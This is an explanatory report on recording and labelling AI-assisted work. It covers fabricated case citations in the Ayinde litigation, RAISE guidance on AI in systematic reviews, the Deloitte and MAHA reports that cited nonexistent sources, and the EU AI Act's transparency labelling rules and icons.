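The weakest point is probably when the junior lawyer moves the memo from the AI tool into the template. She is the last person who knows how the memo was produced, so if she doesn't record it then, everyone who handles the memo later has to guess.

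In *Ayinde*, a similar chain failed. The trainee barrister drafted a homeless man's claim against Haringey council and cited five cases that didn't exist. One had the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates, so someone who checked only that the number existed would have found a match. Haringey Law Centre, which had hired her, filed the claim without looking the cases up. It relied heavily on specialist barristers and had no practice of checking their citations.

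The council's solicitor couldn't find the cases and wrote to the law centre. A paralegal there repeatedly asked the barrister for copies, but the barrister sent only a draft reply, which treated the problem as citation errors that could be corrected later. The supervising solicitor approved it, asking only for "me" and "I" to become "we". With that edit, the law centre adopted the barrister's unverified explanation as its own, though nobody there had seen any of the cases. A judge later ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

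In the related case that the High Court heard at the same time, a solicitor relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. Unreviewed work can therefore enter a firm from outside, where the firm's rules on AI don't apply.

Internal records cleared the paralegal, who appeared to have written the reply because it was sent from her email account. After the client agreed to release the confidential correspondence, emails and call notes showed that she had passed on every question and followed instructions, and the High Court found that she wasn't at fault. A note of who had opened which case would have been more useful, because it would have shown before filing that nobody had opened them.

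Very little evidence has been published on how firms handle this. The law centre's solicitor has told his colleagues to check every citation from any barrister. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't require anyone to mark what they have checked. Garfield Law, an English firm that uses AI to produce simple court documents, had to name solicitors who remain accountable for its work, and a human lawyer oversees every document. No firm or researcher seems to have published a study of whether marking AI memos as unreviewed prevents errors.

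Firms have growing reasons to keep such records. Under Opinion 512, law firm managers should set clear policies on AI and train their staff. The High Court went further in *Ayinde*. It called on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that in similar future cases it would ask whether they had done so. A firm could answer with a policy document, but a list showing who had read each cited case, and when, would be much better evidence that people had followed the policy.

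## How do evidence reviewers and governments mark AI-assisted reports?

A systematic review is an attempt to find and assess all the research on a question, using a method that other researchers could repeat. Guideline writers and ministries trust these reviews because the authors document how they searched, which studies they kept and why. A language model can now write a report that looks like a systematic review even if nobody followed the method.

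### Where AI comes into a systematic review

After writing a protocol, a review team typically works through five stages. The last column of the table gives the position of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of three guidance papers. It is based on an April 2026 summary, *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, by Nested Knowledge, which sells a review tool and has no formal link with RAISE.

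| Stage | What AI can do | Usual check without AI | RAISE's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Suggest search terms or look for studies | A second specialist reviews the search terms | Use for exploring, or alongside an ordinary search |
| Screening | Decide which studies are relevant | Two people decide separately and settle disagreements | Test the tool within the review |
| Data extraction | Copy results and study details into a table | A second person repeats or checks the work | Test the tool within the review |
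| Risk-of-bias rating | Judge how well each study was run | Two people rate each study, or one checks the other | Test within the review, and only as a supplement to human rating |
| Synthesis | Combine findings across studies | The authors test whether the result is robust | Don't use language models to combine results |

Two people usually screen studies for an evidence review because one person can miss relevant ones. Flemyng et al. (2025), in a joint position statement for four organisations that publish evidence reviews, cite an estimate that a single person screening abstracts has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. They suggest that an AI tool could act as the second reviewer. Suppose the tool misses 10% of relevant studies, and the team keeps any study that either the person or the tool selects. Together they would miss 1.3% of relevant studies if their mistakes are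 unrelated, but up to 10% if they tend to miss the same ones.

Screening can't recover a study the search missed. According to Nested Knowledge, some AI search tools have returned fewer than half of the studies that a traditional search found. An excerpt from RAISE published by Cochrane, which produces reviews of health research, accepts AI search agents for getting a sense of the literature but not for the formal search.

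RAISE is strictest about synthesis. A language model can summarise a study, but synthesis also means deciding whether the studies can validly be combined, so RAISE advises against using AI to summarise findings across studies. The ministry adviser's page on phone bans is such a summary. However, RAISE is written for evidence reviewers, and a ministry preparing a briefing doesn't have to follow it.

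### Checking the output or testing the tool

RAISE separates two kinds of human oversight, which Thomas and Hair call verification and validation in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. Verification means people check what the AI produced, normally by reading all of it, and RAISE requires this for drafted text. Validation means the team tests whether the tool works well enough for this review. If it does, the team can use the tool's other decisions without checking each one.

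A team with 10,000 abstracts might have two people screen 500 of them and run an AI tool on the same 500. If the people find 20 relevant abstracts and the tool finds 19 of those, the team might let it screen the other 9,500 alone. The team could then truthfully describe the abstracts as "screened by AI with human oversight", although people had read only 5% of them.

The test also gives only a rough estimate. The software found 19 of 20 relevant abstracts, or 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. A more informative statement would be, "Software screened 9,500 abstracts alone. In a test on 500 others, it found 19 of the 20 that two reviewers considered relevant."

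Thomas and Hair point out that reviewers haven't agreed on how well a tool must perform before they can rely on it. The acceptable error rate presumably depends on the review. A missed study matters less in an early overview of a field than in a review used to decide whether a health service pays for a drug.

### How accurate are the tools?

Independent figures are scarce. Nested Knowledge's website cites an outside evaluation, presented at a health economics conference in 2025, though the company chose which results to highlight. In that evaluation, its full AI workflow found more than 90% of the relevant studies and cut the time needed by about 85%. At 90%, a review with 30 relevant studies would miss three, and one of them could be the largest trial.

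Better evidence should come from Cochrane, which is testing Nested Knowledge and Laser AI, two tools chosen from 48 submissions. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* describes the trial, which compares AI tools with people who screen studies and extract data without them. The trial will cover about 15 Cochrane review updates, and Cochrane was aiming for results in the latter part of 2026. Many earlier evaluations relied on studies by the tools' own developers, according to the trade publication Knowledgespeak.

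Cochrane has said that choosing the two tools isn't an endorsement. A review team that uses one of them still has to show that it suits their review.

### What review authors have to report

The position statement by Flemyng et al. applies to reviews published by Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (healthcare) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's methods or integrity. They remain accountable for the whole review, including the decision to use AI.

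Authors have to declare AI that "makes or suggests judgements". This covers deciding whether a study is eligible, extracting data, rating bias and drafting text about the strength of the evidence. They generally don't have to mention AI that only corrected spelling or grammar. For each declared use, they should report:

- the tool's name and version, and when they used it
- what they used it for
- why it was suitable, including how anyone had tested it
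- any financial or other interest they have in it
- its limitations and how these might affect the review

A label that names the stage where AI was used is more useful than "AI-assisted", because readers then know which stage to check. If AI only extracted the data, for example, it can't have caused a study to be missed during screening.

The 2025 statement asks authors to describe any steps they took to verify AI output "wherever possible and practical", but its model wording has no place for this. In the updated wording that Thomas and Hair present, authors state the degree of human oversight, such as steps to review, verify or override what the AI produced. This is an improvement because authors using the old wording could describe a well-tested tool without revealing whether anyone had looked at its output.

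The declaration still covers a stage of the review rather than individual sentences. It can also appear in the acknowledgements or a supplement, where someone who reads only the summary won't see it. A minister's adviser who copies the main finding into a briefing will probably omit the declaration.

Readers also have to take the declaration on trust. In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) criticise current disclosures in research papers as self-attested and too vague to audit. They propose attaching a card that identifies the model, its settings and the available records of prompts and outputs. These records could show an outsider what the AI contributed. But the only evidence of human checking on their example card is a sentence stating that the authors verified all claims and references, which is as hard to test as an ordinary disclosure.

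NICE, which assesses whether treatments are good value for the NHS, has a broader policy for evidence that drug companies and others submit. In *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, NICE allows AI only where it has demonstrable value, asks the submitting organisation for a clear rationale, and says AI should "augment human involvement, not replace it". NICE last reviewed the statement in August 2024, before the current RAISE guidance, but plans to add best-practice principles from its own work on generative AI.

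### What users of a review tool say they trust

Some review tools build the human check into the software. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested CoSLR, a system that drafts research questions, searches for papers, analyses them and writes a report. CoSLR stops for approval before the search, when choosing papers and before exporting the report. Users can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation.

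Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried the tool for about 15 minutes, then rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". The average was 3.02, the lowest for any positively worded question. But 22 people (35%) answered 4 or 5, and people who expected to save more time tended to trust it more.

Islam and colleagues caution that this measures an attitude, not behaviour. Someone who answered 5 might still read every line before publishing. Participants may also have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three the software already required, which would make a high score less worrying.

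The study didn't measure the accuracy of CoSLR's reports, so it can't show whether a score of 4 reflected too much trust. Nobody completed a full review either. The study is therefore weak evidence that people skip checks, but it suggests that many users are willing to trust unchecked text even when checkpoints are compulsory.

Islam and colleagues recommend more demanding checks where mistakes would do the most damage, such as when choosing studies and writing the final synthesis. For example, users might have to open a cited source or compare a claim with the evidence before continuing. Some users might welcome these checks, since about 70% of participants said they wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand.

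### Two government reports with invented sources

Government reports don't usually go through the checks of a systematic review. In 2025, Australia and the United States each published a report citing works that didn't exist, and neither report disclosed any use of AI when it first appeared.

Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to examine the rules and software the department uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July, cited academic works that don't exist and attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problems, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported them in August.

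The department posted a corrected version in early October. Deloitte had removed the quotation and the false references, and disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department had licensed. The disclosure described how the tool was used in the technical analysis, so it didn't explain where the false references came from. Deloitte didn't say that AI had caused the errors. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

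Deloitte and the department maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. Rudge was less satisfied, because in some places several real references had replaced a single invented one, which suggested to him that the original claims had never rested on a particular source. Finding support for a sentence after writing it is worse than checking the evidence first, because people who search for support are less likely to notice studies that disagree.

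The American report came from the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) commission, led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. It covered chronic disease in children and appeared on 22 May. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited sources didn't seem to exist and that the report had misdescribed others. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she hadn't written a paper on teenage anxiety that the report attributed to her.

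The White House replaced the report the same day. The health department called the problems minor citation and formatting errors and said the substance hadn't changed. Officials didn't disclose any AI use, but the *Washington Post* found that some web addresses in the references contained a tag associated with OpenAI's tools. The tag is good evidence that someone used such a tool while compiling references, but it doesn't show how much of the text AI wrote or whether AI invented the seven sources.

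In both cases, outsiders found the errors because they could look up the reports' references. But the corrections came only after publication, when officials and journalists could already have used the first versions.

### When the EU requires a label

Both reports are the kind of document that Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act covers. The rule requires a label on AI-written text published on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility. Both reports came out before the rule took effect, and neither came from an EU government.

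The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

A text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. Public interest covers subjects such as politics, public services, health and the economy. The guidelines' examples include an AI-written storm warning on a weather service's social media page and an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council. The summary needs a label unless someone has reviewed it, even though a person wrote the article.

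Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text, including its facts. Editorial control can replace human review. It means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. An editorial policy or a review by another AI system isn't enough by itself.

This standard is stricter than the one many of the signatures described earlier have to meet. But a fact-check can still miss an omission, such as a large trial among the 32 studies that the phone-ban summary doesn't use.

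The guidelines also require no label on an AI-written public safety warning if a public official approves it before release and the responsible agency answers for it. This review may be quite light. There are good reasons to send an urgent warning quickly, but the official would still have to examine the facts to meet the general standard.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The guidelines call for easy-to-find contact details for the responsible person, role or organisation. A reader of a ministry's report would then know whom to ask about a false reference, even if they couldn't tell who had checked it.

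### When someone changes a reviewed text

The guidelines are not entirely clear about when an AI change after sign-off cancels the exception. One sentence covers any AI use that modifies, supplements or reformulates the text, while the next refers to "substantive" intervention. Correcting a comma is presumably harmless, but a stylistic change can alter the meaning, as it did in Dr Okafor's note.

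If AI is used to edit a report after it has been approved, the ministry has to either have someone review the changed passage before publication or label the text. It is safest to do the AI editing before the final review, because press officers who shorten an approved report may not know enough about the subject to recognise a substantive change.

### Why briefings and client advice fall outside

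The labelling duty in Article 50(4) doesn't cover internal briefings or a consultant's advice to a client, because they don't reach the public. The duty is meant to protect the public from deception and preserve trust in public information, not to control the quality of documents inside organisations. An unlabelled AI-written briefing could therefore influence a law without breaching it.

The position changes if the ministry later publishes the briefing, and it could then be difficult to decide who must label it. The duty falls on the organisation with authority over how the AI system is used, which the guidelines call the deployer. A company that orders an advertisement but doesn't decide how its agency uses AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, a consultant that uses its own AI tool to write a report for a ministry to publish would normally be responsible for labelling it. Responsibility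 would be less clear in a case like Deloitte's, where the client supplied the tool. A ministry could avoid the problem by requiring consultants to disclose their AI use and checks when they deliver a draft.

### The EU icons and the missing review record

Section 2 of the European Commission's Code of Practice tells organisations how to display the label. For text, it can go at the top or near the headline, and it may cover only the part that AI wrote or changed. The Code offers three free icons, and organisations can also design an equivalent:

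- "AI" with the word "generated", for text entirely produced by AI
- "AI" with the word "modified", for text partly changed by AI
- "AI" alone, for use with further information or another label

In user tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included a word such as "modified". The words describe how AI contributed, but none of the icons indicates whether a person has checked the text. According to the Code, the label isn't meant to tell readers how trustworthy the content is. An organisation that voluntarily labels a carefully reviewed report would need to add a sentence about the review, because readers tend to assume that nobody supervised a text marked only as AI-generated.

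Organisations that sign Section 2 and rely on the review exception need a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review. They don't have to document each review. The Code doesn't give a specific reason for this, but it requires policies to be proportionate to an organisation's size and resources, and it protects editorial independence and journalists' sources. Filing a report on every article would burden a small newspaper. Media companies that follow professional editorial standards can keep using their existing procedures.

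The drawback is that nobody may be able to show afterwards that a review took place. If a regulator asked why a ministry had published an unlabelled report with invented references, the ministry could produce its policy and name the responsible official, but neither would show that anyone had opened the references. The Code lets organisations record more about each review, and a ministry has stronger reasons to do so than a newspaper because it publishes fewer major reports, people may base public spending on them, and it has no confidential journalistic sources to protect.

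By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed Section 2, according to the European Commission. They include the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and Barcelona's provincial council, but no national ministry.
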